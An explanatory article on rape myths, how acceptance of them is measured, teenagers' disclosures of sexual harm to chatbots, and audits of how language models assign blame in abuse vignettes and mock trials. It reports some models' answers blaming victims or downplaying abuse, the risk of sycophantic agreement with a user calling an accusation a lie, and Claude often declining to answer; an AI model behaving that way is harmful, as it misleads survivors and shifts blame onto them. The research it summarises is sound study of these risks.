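# Generative AI, rape myths and attitudes to sexual violence: what chatbots say and what experiments show about their influence

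## Rape myths and the claim that chatbots reinforce them

Rape myths are false or prejudiced beliefs about rape, its victims or its perpetrators that excuse the violence or shift blame for it. Examples include the beliefs that a victim "was asking for it" and that women often invent accusations out of spite. Psychologists have studied rape myths since the 1970s, partly because they can affect what people are willing to call rape and how jurors decide cases.

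Since late 2022, many people have begun asking chatbots such as ChatGPT private questions, including questions about sex, consent and assault. Critics worry that the answers repeat rape myths and so strengthen them. Durham University (2026) raised a similar concern when announcing a report co-written by its law professor Clare McGlynn, saying that chatbots allow role-plays of rape with few safeguards, "risking the normalisation and legitimisation of this abuse". Showing that these role-plays normalise abuse would require evidence that they change people's attitudes or behaviour, as well as evidence that chatbots allow them.

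### What makes a belief a rape myth

*Cultural Myths and Supports for Rape* (Burt, 1980), the usual starting point, defined rape myths as "prejudicial, stereotyped, or false beliefs about rape, rape victims, and rapists". Under this definition, a prejudicial belief can count as a rape myth even if nobody can show it to be false. Burt drew on interviews with a random sample of 598 Minnesota adults in early 1977. People agreed more with rape myths if they held stereotyped views of the sexes, saw sexual relationships as a contest in which each side exploits the other, or accepted violence between people. Younger and better educated respondents agreed less.

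Burt also suggested that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs protect them from feeling vulnerable. Someone who thinks a victim did something to deserve the assault can also think that a careful person is safe.

In *Rape Myths*, Lonsway and Fitzgerald (1994) tightened the definition to attitudes and "generally false beliefs" about rape that many people hold, that last over time, and that serve to deny and justify men's sexual aggression against women. Unlike Burt's definition, theirs requires that the belief be common and that it serve this function. It keeps falsity as a criterion but softens it to "generally false".

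The German social psychologist Gerd Bohner and colleagues later dropped falsity from the definition. They define a rape myth as any descriptive or prescriptive belief about sexual violence that serves to deny, downplay or justify it. The change makes sense because falsity can be hard or impossible to establish. "A woman who goes home with a man should expect sex" is a claim about what ought to happen, so no statistic could refute it. "Many women secretly want to be forced" is hard to disprove because a believer can dismiss every denial. Researchers also disagree about how many rape reports are false, but the belief that women lie about rape serves to excuse the accused whatever the true number is.

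Defining rape myths by their function also has a drawback, because someone has to judge what function a statement serves. "Drinking raises the risk of assault" may be sound advice in a leaflet for new students, but it shifts blame onto a woman who has asked whether her rape was her own fault. Anyone who codes chatbot answers for rape myths faces this difficulty, and two careful coders may disagree.

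### The main families

A widely used questionnaire sorts rape myths into four families: she asked for it, she lied, he did not mean it, and it was not really rape. *Rape Myths & Facts*, a guide for students at an American university from the WashU Relationship & Sexual Violence Prevention Center, includes examples of three. These are the myths that a survivor "asked for it" by being seductive, careless or drunk, that the rapist acted on a sexual urge he could not control, and that it was not really rape if the victim did not fight back. The guide counters the last myth by explaining that freezing is a normal response to trauma. Burt's example of the myth about lying is the claim that women cry rape "only when they've been jilted or have something to cover up".

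Some myths look like simple errors of fact. The guide lists the belief that most rapists are strangers, when most victims know their attacker. That belief supports the fourth family of myths, since someone who thinks of rape as a stranger's crime may not see an assault by a boyfriend as rape.

The WashU Relationship & Sexual Violence Prevention Center lists myths about male victims, namely that men cannot be sexually assaulted, that women cannot assault them, that only gay men are assaulted, and that an erection or ejaculation proves consent. Most of these are extreme forms of "it was not really rape" that treat the crime as impossible. Read literally, Lonsway and Fitzgerald's wording excludes them because it covers only aggression against women.

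People also apply rape myths to intimate images shared without consent. The most common is "she should never have taken the picture", a version of "she asked for it". For *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, asked 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 who is to blame if a nude photo or video of someone "gets out". Of these, 22% blamed only the person pictured and another 13% mostly blamed that person. The combined 35% was down from 49% in 2019. *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026) audits chatbots for rape myths about such images by sending them controlled prompts and coding their answers.

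### Beliefs, judgements, intentions and acts

Arguments about rape myths often slide between four different things.

A general belief is what a person thinks about rape overall, for instance that women often lie about it. Researchers call the strength of a person's agreement with such myths "myth acceptance" and measure it with a questionnaire. A blame judgement concerns one case, such as whether a woman who had been drinking with the man who assaulted her bears some responsibility. Victim blame and perpetrator blame are separate, since a person can hold the man fully responsible and still think worse of the woman. An intention is what someone expects to do, such as report an assault, step in at a party or continue sexual advances after a refusal. An act is what the person does, such as committing an assault, telling a friend who survived one to keep quiet, or voting to acquit as a juror.

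The four do not always go together. In Thorn's survey, 35% of the children put most or all of the blame on the person pictured, yet only 3% said they had ever passed on someone's nude image without consent. The gap is wide, even though children may under-report such behaviour. The blame question described no particular case, so it is closer to a measure of general belief than of judgement. Evidence that a chatbot raises agreement with a rape myth would not show that it causes assaults, and a study of one blame judgement may not measure general beliefs at all.

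### How a chatbot could acquire a myth, or lose one

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), which developers build in two broad stages. They first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Then people, or other models following written rules, rate sample answers, and developers train the model further to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely, which is called tuning. The company that runs the chatbot may also add standing instructions and filters.

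Training text can supply both a myth and its correction. On the related subject of intimate partner violence, *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) warns that models may absorb biases from internet text and so treat victims differently according to gender. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) covers popular errors, such as the belief that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and notes that a model has probably been trained on text that refutes these errors as well as text that repeats them. The models did better than people on those myths.

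Rape myths may be harder to dispel, because people often express them through a story or a question ("why did she go up to his room?") and seldom as a direct claim that a debunker could quote.

Developers can also change the training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which aims to shape a model's conduct from the start of training, has content rules that list "rape myths and victim-blaming" as harmful. The rules cover text that shifts responsibility to the victim because of clothing, behaviour, intoxication or relationship status, and text that treats sexual violence as exaggerated, invited or secretly desired. Fiction and journalism about sexual violence do not automatically break the rules. Some such exception is necessary because a crude filter would also remove text that refutes the myths.

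Later tuning seems to have changed how models write about the subject. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) sorted the output of 15 OpenAI models into clusters by topic and looked for clusters with "rape" or "raped" among their eight most characteristic words. Of the fifteen it found, fourteen came from older models, from GPT-2 to text-davinci-002, and in all fourteen, prompts about women outnumbered the others. The other was a small cluster from text-davinci-003, in which prompts about men dominated. GPT-4 and GPT-5 models had none, and when clusters from that era were characterized by words such as "harassment" and "abuse", the text consisted of refusals or prohibitions.

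This is good evidence that the crude material went away, but weaker evidence about myths, because an answer can blame a victim without using the word "rape". *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* argues that discrimination changed form across model generations and did not shrink. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training text, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning alone caused the change.

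Tuning could even make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, praise or avoid challenging its user, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. If a man writes that his ex-girlfriend is calling a drunken night rape because she regrets it, a sycophantic model may accept his account, though it would reject the general claim that women lie about rape if asked directly.

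### The claim as five premises

"Chatbots reinforce rape myths" sounds like one claim. It rests on at least five:

1. Language models produce myth-consistent output, that is, text that states, implies or acts on a rape myth, whatever its effect on the reader.
2. People meet that output in ordinary use.
3. Exposure to a rape myth can change a person's judgement.
4. Conversation with a chatbot can change a person's beliefs.
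5. Such a change happens for beliefs about sexual violence in particular, and it lasts.

Different kinds of study can test each premise. An audit can establish the first without human readers. Experiments that don't involve AI can support the third, and experiments on chatbots and politics can support the fourth. Together, these findings would not prove the fifth. A person may change their mind about a tax after ten minutes with a chatbot but keep their beliefs about sex and blame, which are tied to identity and experience. Or those beliefs may change and then revert within a week. Testing the fifth premise requires a single study that has people use a chatbot, measures their beliefs about sexual violence and follows up later.

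If conversation with a chatbot changes beliefs, a chatbot that corrects rape myths could weaken belief in them. The third and fourth premises apply in either direction, so whether chatbots reinforce or weaken the myths depends on what they write and for whom.

"Reinforce" is also ambiguous. It can mean creating a belief, as when a thirteen-year-old with no view on the matter comes to believe, because a chatbot said so, that sending a photo means consenting to its spread. It can mean strengthening a belief, as when someone who half suspected that drunk women share the blame becomes sure of it after talking to a chatbot. Or it can mean leaving a belief uncorrected, as when a survivor asks a chatbot whether it counts as rape if she never said no, gets a vague answer, and goes on thinking that it does not.

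The third meaning is the easiest to overlook because the person's views do not change, so a questionnaire given before and after the conversation would show the same score. To detect the harm, a study would need a comparison group that asked the same question and got a clear answer. This kind of reinforcement may also be the most common of the three, since a tuned model gives a vague or evasive answer more readily than an openly prejudiced one.

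### Who takes these experiences to a chatbot

How many people see chatbot answers containing rape myths depends on how many use chatbots, how many of those users bring up sexual violence, and how often the answers contain a myth. There are now survey figures for the first two.

The most detailed figures come from Australia. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026, using quotas and weights to match the national population. They asked whether, before the age of 18, anyone had shared sexual images of the respondent without consent or an adult had asked them online for sexual talk or images. Of the sample, 14.9% reported at least one of these experiences. They report that 18.7% of these victims had told an AI such as ChatGPT, while 13.2% had told an authority,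 such as a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. Boys were more likely than girls to have told an AI (27.1% against 14.6%).

Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) used the comparison with authorities as its headline, but the difference is less certain than it appears. The 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, at 12.9% to 24.4% for AI and 8.3% to 18.2% for authorities. It is also unclear which respondents the percentages cover. Although 288 respondents reported victimisation, the chart with these percentages has a base of 188, about the number who said they had told anyone. If the percentages are shares of those 188, about 12% of all victims told an AI and about 9% told an authority.

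The figures on who told only an AI are inconsistent too. Cubitt and colleagues report that 65.7% of victims told someone and 64.6% told at least one human, which leaves only about 1% who told an AI alone. But they also write that only 18.9% of those who told an AI also told a human, which would mean that most of them told only an AI. The true share of victims who told only an AI may be higher than the survey suggests, because the survey first asked "Did you ever tell anyone about any of this?" and showed a list that included a chatbot only to those who answered yes. A teenager who had told ChatGPT but no person could reasonably have answered no.

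People in this age group commonly use chatbots for personal matters. In the whole Australian sample, including non-victims, 36.6% asked an AI for life advice at least once a week and 22.2% asked it for counselling on personal problems.

Thorn's American survey, from November and December 2025, suggests a similar pattern among younger children. Two thirds of the sample had used a chatbot or AI companion. Of those who had had an online sexual interaction, 15% responded in part by telling a chatbot about it or seeking its guidance, compared with 7% of those who had experienced bullying or discomfort online. In a separate question about whom they had turned to for support, 9% named a chatbot. The 15% is roughly 40 children, recruited through their parents from an opt-in panel. "Online sexual interaction" also includes messages and nude images from other children, so the American and Australian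 percentages do not measure the same thing.

The evidence on adult survivors is thinner. In *Intentional By Design*, an article for the survivors' organisation Our Wave, Holden (2026) cites a survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors, and writes that at least one in four were using chatbots to help process their experiences. It is unclear whether this means one in four survivors or one in four respondents. The sample sizes match those in the National Sexual Violence Resource Center's *Bridging the Gaps* (2026), which gives no figure for chatbots. Its respondents, recruited through online research platforms and social media, most often got information on sexual harm from social media, news, friends and family, websites and search engines.

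Search engines also show AI-written answers, so people can read an AI's account of rape without choosing to consult a chatbot. Surveys that ask about chatbot use will miss some of these encounters. Holden cites a finding that people click through to a source only 8% of the time when an AI summary appears above the results.

In *Bridging the Gaps*, 51.6% of the survivors had felt that their experience "wasn't serious enough" to seek help. This figure doesn't measure acceptance of rape myths, and people play down what happened to them for many reasons. But survivors who already doubt that their experience was serious may find it harder to dismiss a chatbot's answer that reinforces that doubt.

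None of these surveys recorded what the chatbot replied, and Thorn acknowledges that less is known about the quality of the support. A girl who told a chatbot that a classmate had passed her picture round would have given the same survey answer whether the chatbot gave her a helpline number and told her plainly that she was not at fault, or asked why she had sent the picture.

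## How acceptance of rape myths is measured

Respondents to a rape myth acceptance questionnaire rate how much they agree with each statement in a list, and researchers add up or average the ratings to get a score. Some researchers give the same questionnaires to language models, but the score then describes the model's output rather than anyone's beliefs.

### The older scales

Burt built her scale to test feminist writers' claim that rape myths were widespread and linked to other attitudes to sex and violence. Respondents rate eleven of its 19 items, including the claim that any healthy woman can fight off a rapist, on a seven-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. For two more items, they estimate what share of reported rapes women have made up, either out of anger at the man or to explain a pregnancy. For the other six, they rate how likely they would be to believe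 a claim of rape from particular people, among them a best friend, a black woman, a white woman and a young boy.

Burt combined the answers into one score, with no subscales. The score had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.875. Alpha measures reliability, and it approaches 1 when answers to the different items are strongly correlated. A high alpha shows that the items are consistent with each other, but not that they measure what they are meant to.

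More than half of the Minnesota sample agreed that a woman who goes to a man's home on a first date implies she is willing to have sex. Later samples have tended to agree with such items much less. For *Contact with Counter-Stereotypical Women Predicts Less Sexism, Less Rape Myth Acceptance*, Taschler and West (2016) gave eleven of the items to 170 British men, who averaged 2.02 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The British men were mostly young and recruited online, so the two samples are not directly comparable.

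The wording has dated too. Several items concern women who go braless, hitchhike or engage in "necking or petting". A respondent today may reject these items because they sound old-fashioned, yet hold the same view of women who use dating apps.

Payne, Lonsway and Fitzgerald published the Illinois Rape Myth Acceptance Scale in 1999. In *She Asked for It?*, a study of Norwegian court decisions, Rinde, Vučić and colleagues (2024) write that the Illinois scale replaced the 1980 scale because the older one had outdated language and statistical weaknesses. The full version has 45 items, including five unscored fillers, and respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Its seven subscales cover the beliefs that she asked for it, that she wanted it, that she lied, that he did not mean to, that it was not really rape, that rape is trivial, and that rape is a deviant event, remote from ordinary life.

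A short form has 17 scored items, including the claim that many women lead a man on and then "cry rape". Researchers usually report the results as a single score. Gerger, Kley and colleagues (2007), in *The Acceptance of Modern Myths About Sexual Aggression (AMMSA) Scale*, found alphas between 0.87 and 0.91 for the short form in five samples.

McMahon and Farmer updated the scale in 2011, rewording the items in the language of American students, such as "slutty" clothes and "hooking up". Their version has 22 items and four subscales, which match the four families of myth described earlier. A study that reports the subscales separately could detect whether a chatbot persuades people that women lie about rape without changing their other beliefs.

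Studies use the updated scale with different numbers of items and answer options. *I Blame Therefore it Was* (Dawtry, Cozzolino and Callan) used all 22 items with five answer options and found alphas of 0.92 to 0.94. *Rape Myth Acceptance is Lower and Predicts Harsher Evaluations of Rape* (Nyúl, Nariman and colleagues, 2021) used 18 items in Hungarian with seven options and found alphas of 0.90 to 0.91. An average of 2 is a quarter of the way up the scale with five options but a sixth of the way up with seven, so readers can't compare the raw averages.

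### Why low scores are hard to interpret

Most people also disagree with blunt items, a problem that new wording did not solve. In the original Illinois study, American students averaged 2.1 (women) and 2.7 (men) out of 7. Researchers call this bunching of scores at the bottom of a scale a floor effect.

A low score can mean that a person rejects the myth, knows which answer is respectable, or holds a milder version of the belief that the item doesn't capture. This makes the fall in scores over recent decades hard to interpret. Rinde and colleagues note that some researchers attribute the fall partly to people giving answers that make them look good (socially desirable answering). Attitudes may well have changed too. Abrams (2025), in *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming and Perpetrator Culpability for Sexual Violence*, compared representative Scottish surveys from 2014 and 2019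 and found that people blamed victims less and held perpetrators more culpable in 2019. But a survey can't show how much of such a shift is a change in what people think rather than in what they are willing to tell an interviewer.

### The AMMSA scale

Gerger and colleagues suspected that people had learned to reject the cruder myths while still accepting subtler ones. Researchers on racism and sexism had faced the same difficulty and begun to use less obvious statements, such as that discrimination is no longer a problem. Gerger and colleagues followed their example, writing 60 items in German, keeping 30 and translating those into English. Respondents rate each item from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). One item is that many women mistake a well-meant gesture for a sexual assault, and another is that male sexuality is like a steam boiler that has to let off pressure.

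The items cover denial of the problem's extent, resentment of victims' demands, opposition to policies that help victims, the idea that male coercion is natural in relationships, and excuses for perpetrators. These themes guided the writing but are not subscales, because the answers fitted a single overall score best. Across four studies with 1,279 people, alpha was between 0.90 and 0.95. When some of them answered again weeks later, their two scores correlated at between 0.67 and 0.88. (A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation.)

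Scores on the new scale were further from the bottom of the range. In the English-language internet sample, men averaged 3.60 on the AMMSA and 2.52 on the short Illinois form, and women averaged 3.18 and 2.04. Gerger and colleagues deliberately kept items that had drawn some agreement in their first study, so the higher scores don't show that people believe more myths than the Illinois scale had indicated. The advantage of higher scores is that they have room to fall as well as rise. The two scales rank people in much the same order, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.88.

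AMMSA scores were also unrelated to a measure of impression management, the tendency to present oneself favourably. This is only mildly reassuring, because a sample item is about telling lies when one has to, and a person can admit to that while hiding what they think of rape victims. Gerger and colleagues did not report the same check for the Illinois form, so it is unclear whether the AMMSA does better on this point.

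Some AMMSA items may also measure something other than belief in a myth. English speakers agreed most that robbery victims get far less psychological support than rape victims (average 4.35) and that politicians take up the subject of rape mainly for media attention (4.32). Someone could agree with the item about politicians out of contempt for them. A feminist critic of pornography could agree with another item, that many rapes are partly due to the way the media depict sex. The item stating that victims now receive enough help is partly a factual claim about local services.

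By Bohner's definition, such statements are myths if they serve to play down sexual violence, but a questionnaire answer doesn't reveal what purpose the statement serves for the respondent. Answers to the politicians item also correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale (r = 0.37), compared with 0.69 for the item that many women exaggerate male violence. In the internet samples, total scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.52 with right-wing authoritarianism and with a preference for social hierarchy. The scale's overlap with the Illinois form is much larger, so these correlations do not make it a test of politics. But if a chatbot convinced someone that the local women's shelter was well funded, that person's AMMSA score could rise with no change in their view of victims. Studies that use the scale should therefore report which items' answers changed.

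Small differences in wording can also affect scores. The English version has an item about a woman who invites a man home for coffee after "a night out", while the German version, through an oversight, mentions a visit to a disco. German speakers scored lower than English speakers on most items but higher on this one, averaging 3.65 compared with 2.39.

### Myths about online sexual violence

Many of the older items describe situations in which two people are physically together. An item about bruises, or about going to a man's room, can't measure the belief that a girl who sends a photo has agreed to let it be shared. Researchers need a different scale for the teenagers who tell chatbots about leaked images.

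*Liking You Doesn't Mean I Want Your Dickpic* (Vizcaíno-Cuenca, Carretero-Dios and Romero-Sánchez, 2026) used a separate measure of myths about "cyber-sexual violence", which covers beliefs about its nature, causes and consequences and about who is responsible. In the experiment, 218 Spanish women read about a woman who received an unsolicited picture of a man's genitals. Women who accepted more of the myths judged the incident more positively. When the woman in the story had earlier shown sexual interest in the man, participants who judged the incident more positively also reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The link between myths and reactions is a correlation, because the experiment varied the story and not the participants' beliefs.

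### A worked example

In this invented example, a scale has 20 items, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A respondent rates twelve items 1, four items 2, two items 3 and the remaining two items 5. The ratings add up to 36, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 1.8.

Now suppose that a researcher assigns 200 people by chance to two groups of 100. One group talks to a chatbot that repeats rape myths and afterwards averages 2.22. The other group talks to it about cooking and averages 1.90. In both groups the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 0.80. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

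d = (2.22 − 1.90) / 0.80 = 0.40

This difference would appear if each person in the first group moved up one step on about six of the 20 items. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare results from scales with different numbers of answer options.

A floor effect can hide a change in people's views. For example, two groups of five people might start with identical views before a chatbot corrects a myth for one group and lowers each member's real agreement by one point. A blunt item can miss some or all of that change because its scale stops at 1. A subtler item on the same theme can record the whole change if everyone finds it four points easier to agree with.

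| | Control group | Corrected group | Difference in averages | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement, if the blunt item had no floor | −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 | −3, −2, −1, 0, 2 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Answers to the blunt item | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Answers to the subtler item | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1.0 | 0.52 |

On the blunt item, four of the five people in the corrected group give the same answer as their counterparts in the control group, although their views have changed. The floor would also hide part of a rise in agreement. If the chatbot had raised everyone's real agreement by one point, the average on the blunt item would have risen by only 0.4, because three of the five would still have ticked 1. A study that uses blunt items and finds no effect may therefore have missed a real one.

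### Judgements about a case

Researchers measure blame in a particular case by asking people to read and rate a vignette, a short written case whose details can be varied. Dawtry and colleagues measured victim blame with four statements, including that the woman brought the situation on herself and that it was her own fault. Respondents rated each statement from 1 to 7, and the scale's alpha was about 0.95.

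Nyúl and colleagues surveyed 1,007 Hungarians, using one question to measure how responsible they held the woman and another to measure how far they considered the event rape. Each person judged two cases. In one, the woman screamed, tried to escape and went to the police the same night. In the other, she said many times that she did not want sex but did not resist physically, and later found it hard to work with the police. On seven-point scales, victim blame averaged 1.42 for the woman who resisted physically and 3.36 for the woman who did not. Ratings of the event as rape averaged 6.70 and 4.96, respectively. Everyone read the cases in the same order, which may have increased the difference. Still, the same people judged two cases very differently even though both women had refused, so a study that tests only one vignette provides little evidence of how its participants would judge another.

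Perpetrator blame needs a separate question from victim blame, because the two judgements can be linked to different attitudes. In a vignette experiment with 161 people, Strömwall, Landström and Alfredsson (2014) found that those who believed more strongly that the world is just and people get what they deserve blamed the victim more and the perpetrator less. In the Scottish surveys, however, Abrams linked the fall in victim blame to more liberal views on gender roles, and the rise in perceived perpetrator culpability to a decline in authoritarian attitudes.

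### What the scores predict

People with higher myth acceptance scores blame victims more. Gerger and colleagues gave some participants the AMMSA first and four vignettes several weeks later, and the correlations between score and victim blame ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. This design makes it unlikely that reading the vignettes shaped the scores, but it doesn't show that myth acceptance causes victim blame. The two measures also overlap, because the scales contain general statements that blame victims. Dawtry and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for the Illinois scale, which had a correlation of 0.77 with victim blame in their research.

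In the Hungarian survey, rape myth acceptance scores predicted blame better for the woman who had not fought back than for the woman who screamed. Nyúl and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on rape myths to interpret unclear cases. A floor effect may also contribute, since almost nobody blamed the woman who screamed and there was little variation to predict.

Men with higher scores also tend to say they are more willing to commit rape, though this link is less reliable. Taschler and West found a correlation of 0.35. Gerger and colleagues found 0.67 among 27 German-speaking men but only 0.15 among 33 English-speaking men. They also cite an average of 0.26 from eleven earlier studies that used Burt's scale. The men were reporting what they might do, and these correlations don't show that accepting myths leads to assault.

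In mock trials, where volunteers act as jurors, higher scorers tend to rate the defendant as less guilty. Dawtry and colleagues describe an experiment in which this link was stronger when a photograph presented as the crime scene contained cues such as a wine bottle and glasses. The British Psychological Society's *Victim-blaming language results in shorter sexual assault sentences* (2025) mentions another study in which jurors who believed more rape myths were more likely to acquit. Although experimenters could choose which photograph jurors saw, they could not choose what jurors believed, so something else, such as hostility towards women, might explain both the beliefs and the verdicts.

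Myth acceptance is also related to what people remember. Dawtry and colleagues had 255 people complete the Illinois scale and read about a date rape. After reading an unrelated text about coffee, the participants recalled details of the case, such as how often the woman said no and how much force the man used. Those who scored higher on the scale tended to remember the case as closer to the myths (r = 0.25). Misremembering the case may have led them to blame the woman, or they may have blamed her at once and then remembered the case in a way that justified it.

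Dawtry and colleagues tested whether distorted memories of a case lead people to blame the victim, or whether blaming her distorts their memories. They asked some of 424 people leading questions, such as how full "the wine bottle" was when the bottle in the photograph had held a soft drink. Accuracy on the planted details was 56% in this group and 73% among those asked neutral questions, but victim blame was no higher (2.27 against 2.37 out of 7). In two other experiments, participants read a version of the case that made the woman seem either more or less at fault. Those who read the more blaming version remembered other details in a way that fitted the myths better (d = 0.29 among 357 people and d = 0.78 among 203).

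Blame therefore seems to come before the distorted memory. The larger effect may be inflated, because participants in that experiment who read the version meant to increase blame were told that the woman had not resisted physically. When they were asked to recall how much force the man had used, some may have inferred it from that detail. Dawtry and colleagues also varied the case, not participants' belief in rape myths, so they did not show that the myths caused the blame. If blame does come first, a chatbot that only corrects a user's facts about a case may do little to change the user's view of the victim.

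The evidence closest to real decisions comes from Norway, where Rinde and colleagues screened 2,054 Court of Appeal decisions from 2013 to 2023. They found 51 that described the victim's behaviour in terms resembling the "she asked for it" items. Most of these victims had kissed the defendant or been intimate with him beforehand, and many had gone to a room alone with him. A few decisions mentioned clothing. Defendants in these cases received an average of 25.3 months in prison (median 24), compared with 41.7 months (median 48) in 51 matched cases without such descriptions. These figures count acquittals as zero months, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded acquittals.

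The difference was about 16 months after adjustment for medical evidence, violence and the defendant's age. With a randomly chosen comparison group, the adjusted difference was about 9 months, and the unadjusted difference was not statistically significant.

Rinde and colleagues found only a correlation between the language and shorter sentences for defendants, although the British Psychological Society's headline presents the language as the cause. They coded factual descriptions, not statements that the victim was to blame. A judge may record that a woman kissed the defendant because the court had to decide whether she consented, and difficulty establishing consent may itself lead to shorter sentences or acquittals.

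The study also did not measure what the judges believed. An earlier survey, *Voldtektsmyter og kjønnssjåvinisme blant norske lekdommere og fagdommere* (Bendixen, Helle and colleagues, 2014), found low myth acceptance among 48 professional and 243 lay judges in Norway. Rinde and colleagues suggest that the judges may have given socially desirable answers or may be unaware of how far myths influence them. It is also possible that the judges answered honestly and the cases differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

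## How language models assign blame in described cases

Researchers can give a language model the kind of vignette psychologists use with people and record whom the model blames. This tests only the first premise, that models produce output consistent with rape myths.

### How a vignette audit works

For example, researchers might invent a case in which a 17-year-old girl sends her boyfriend a nude photo, and he posts it in a class group chat after they break up. They would write two versions that differ only in how long the couple had been together, three weeks or two years. Any consistent difference between the model's answers must then come from that detail.

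The researchers give the model each version in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They ask how responsible the girl is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a 1 in one run and a 3 in the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The researchers repeat each prompt many times and average the ratings to account for this variation. If they also ask for an explanation, coders use written rules to classify the answers, for example as blaming the girl or not.

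The averages show how much blame a model's answers put on the girl and whether that amount changes with the length of the relationship. Suppose model A averages 3.0 for both versions, while model B averages 1.0 for the two-year relationship and 2.0 for the three-week one. Model A's answers put more blame on the girl, but only model B's vary with how long she had known the boy, which has no bearing on whether he was entitled to post the picture. A ranking of models should state which of the two results it uses.

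Auditors use research on people to choose which details of a case to vary. *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents* notes that people blame victims for taking the picture, especially when the victims shared it for self-expression or to attract someone who was not a romantic partner. By varying the relationship and the victim's part in making the image, auditors can test whether a model's answers follow the same pattern.

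### Two audits of online sexual abuse

In *Reproduced by the Machine* (*Journal of Interpersonal Violence*, May 2026), Peleg-Koriat and colleagues applied the method to the sharing of intimate images without consent. They gave ten vignettes to four models: xAI's Grok 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vignettes differed in the length of the relationship, the survivor's role and how much of the body the image exposed.

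All four models named the perpetrator as the main person to blame, according to a summary by Omnicuris, an education site for doctors. Some answers still agreed with rape myths. Grok 3 agreed with them most, particularly in the more complex scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed least. Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to answer when the image was highly exposing.

A model can blame the perpetrator most and still assign the victim considerable blame, for example by rating his responsibility at 6 out of 7 and the victim's at 4. Omnicuris ranks the models without giving their scores, so the gap between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be large or small. Having only ten vignettes may also make it hard to separate the effects of the three details. With two options each, the details make eight combinations, which ten vignettes can't cover equally often unless each came in several versions.

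Michal Dolev-Cohen of Oranim College in Israel led a similar audit on the online sexual abuse of adolescents, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. Kahan (2026) described the results for the Israeli news site ynet in *נפגעת מינית? יש צ'אטבוטים שעלולים להאשים אותך* ("Sexually abused? Some chatbots may blame you"). Dolev-Cohen gave Grok, GPT, Gemini and Claude identical descriptions of the abuse but varied the background, such as how close-knit the girl's family was and the social norms around her.

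The answers from all four models identified the events as abuse. Grok's answers put heavy responsibility on the girl, treated her earlier behaviour as an important cause and gave the offender less responsibility than any other model's did. They also varied greatly with the background. GPT's answers attributed some responsibility to the girl's behaviour and were the only ones to suggest that the situation might resolve itself without outside help, especially when the family was supportive. Claude's and Gemini's answers consistently put the least blame on the girl and rated the harm as serious whatever her family was like.

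| Model family | Peleg-Koriat and colleagues: shared intimate images | Dolev-Cohen: online abuse of adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Most agreement with myths | Most blame on the girl, least on the offender |
| GPT | Between Grok and Gemini | Some blame on the girl |
| Claude | Between Grok and Gemini, with many refusals | Least blame, together with Gemini |
| Gemini | Least agreement with myths | Least blame, together with Claude |

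The two rankings are compatible, but with only four models they could easily agree by chance. A random order in Dolev-Cohen's audit would still put Grok first and Gemini in the lower half about one time in six. Kahan also gives no scores and names the models without their versions, so the two audits may not have tested the same ones. The agreement is modest evidence that Grok's result did not depend on one set of cases.

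Kahan attributes the differences to each model's history and how its company tuned it. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, training text and standing instructions.

Neither ranking shows whether a model blames victims more than people do. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same vignettes. Adair and Senn (2026), in *The Role of Rape Myth Acceptance, Situational Context, and Gender*, studied how people perceive the victims and perpetrators of image-based abuse, but the Hungarian survey showed that judgements can change sharply from one case to another.

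### Models as mock jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappala and colleagues, 2025) compared language models directly with people by repeating a sexual assault trial experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run with human mock jurors in 2023. The eight-page trial transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race, his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, giving 2,304 answers.

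The delay in reporting matters most here because one stereotype is that victims of "real" rape report it at once. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.6 times as high after a five-year delay as after a 35-year delay. Among the human jurors, delay had made little difference.

This could reflect a rape myth, but a juror can also doubt testimony about events 35 years ago without thinking that the accuser is lying. Sun and colleagues asked the models to rate the accuser's memory and credibility before giving a verdict. Longer delays went with lower ratings of memory (r = −0.19) and only slightly lower ratings of credibility (r = −0.07). The answers therefore linked delay more to fading memory than to a false accusation. Asking about memory first could have made it affect the verdicts more, but shorter delays also led to more guilty verdicts in a pilot without those questions.

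Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly refused to choose, but both OpenAI models chose the case with the shorter delay every time. When the models judged each transcript separately, the same preference appeared only as a moderate difference in odds. A forced choice can make a slight tendency look absolute, so auditors can't compare its results with those of separate ratings.

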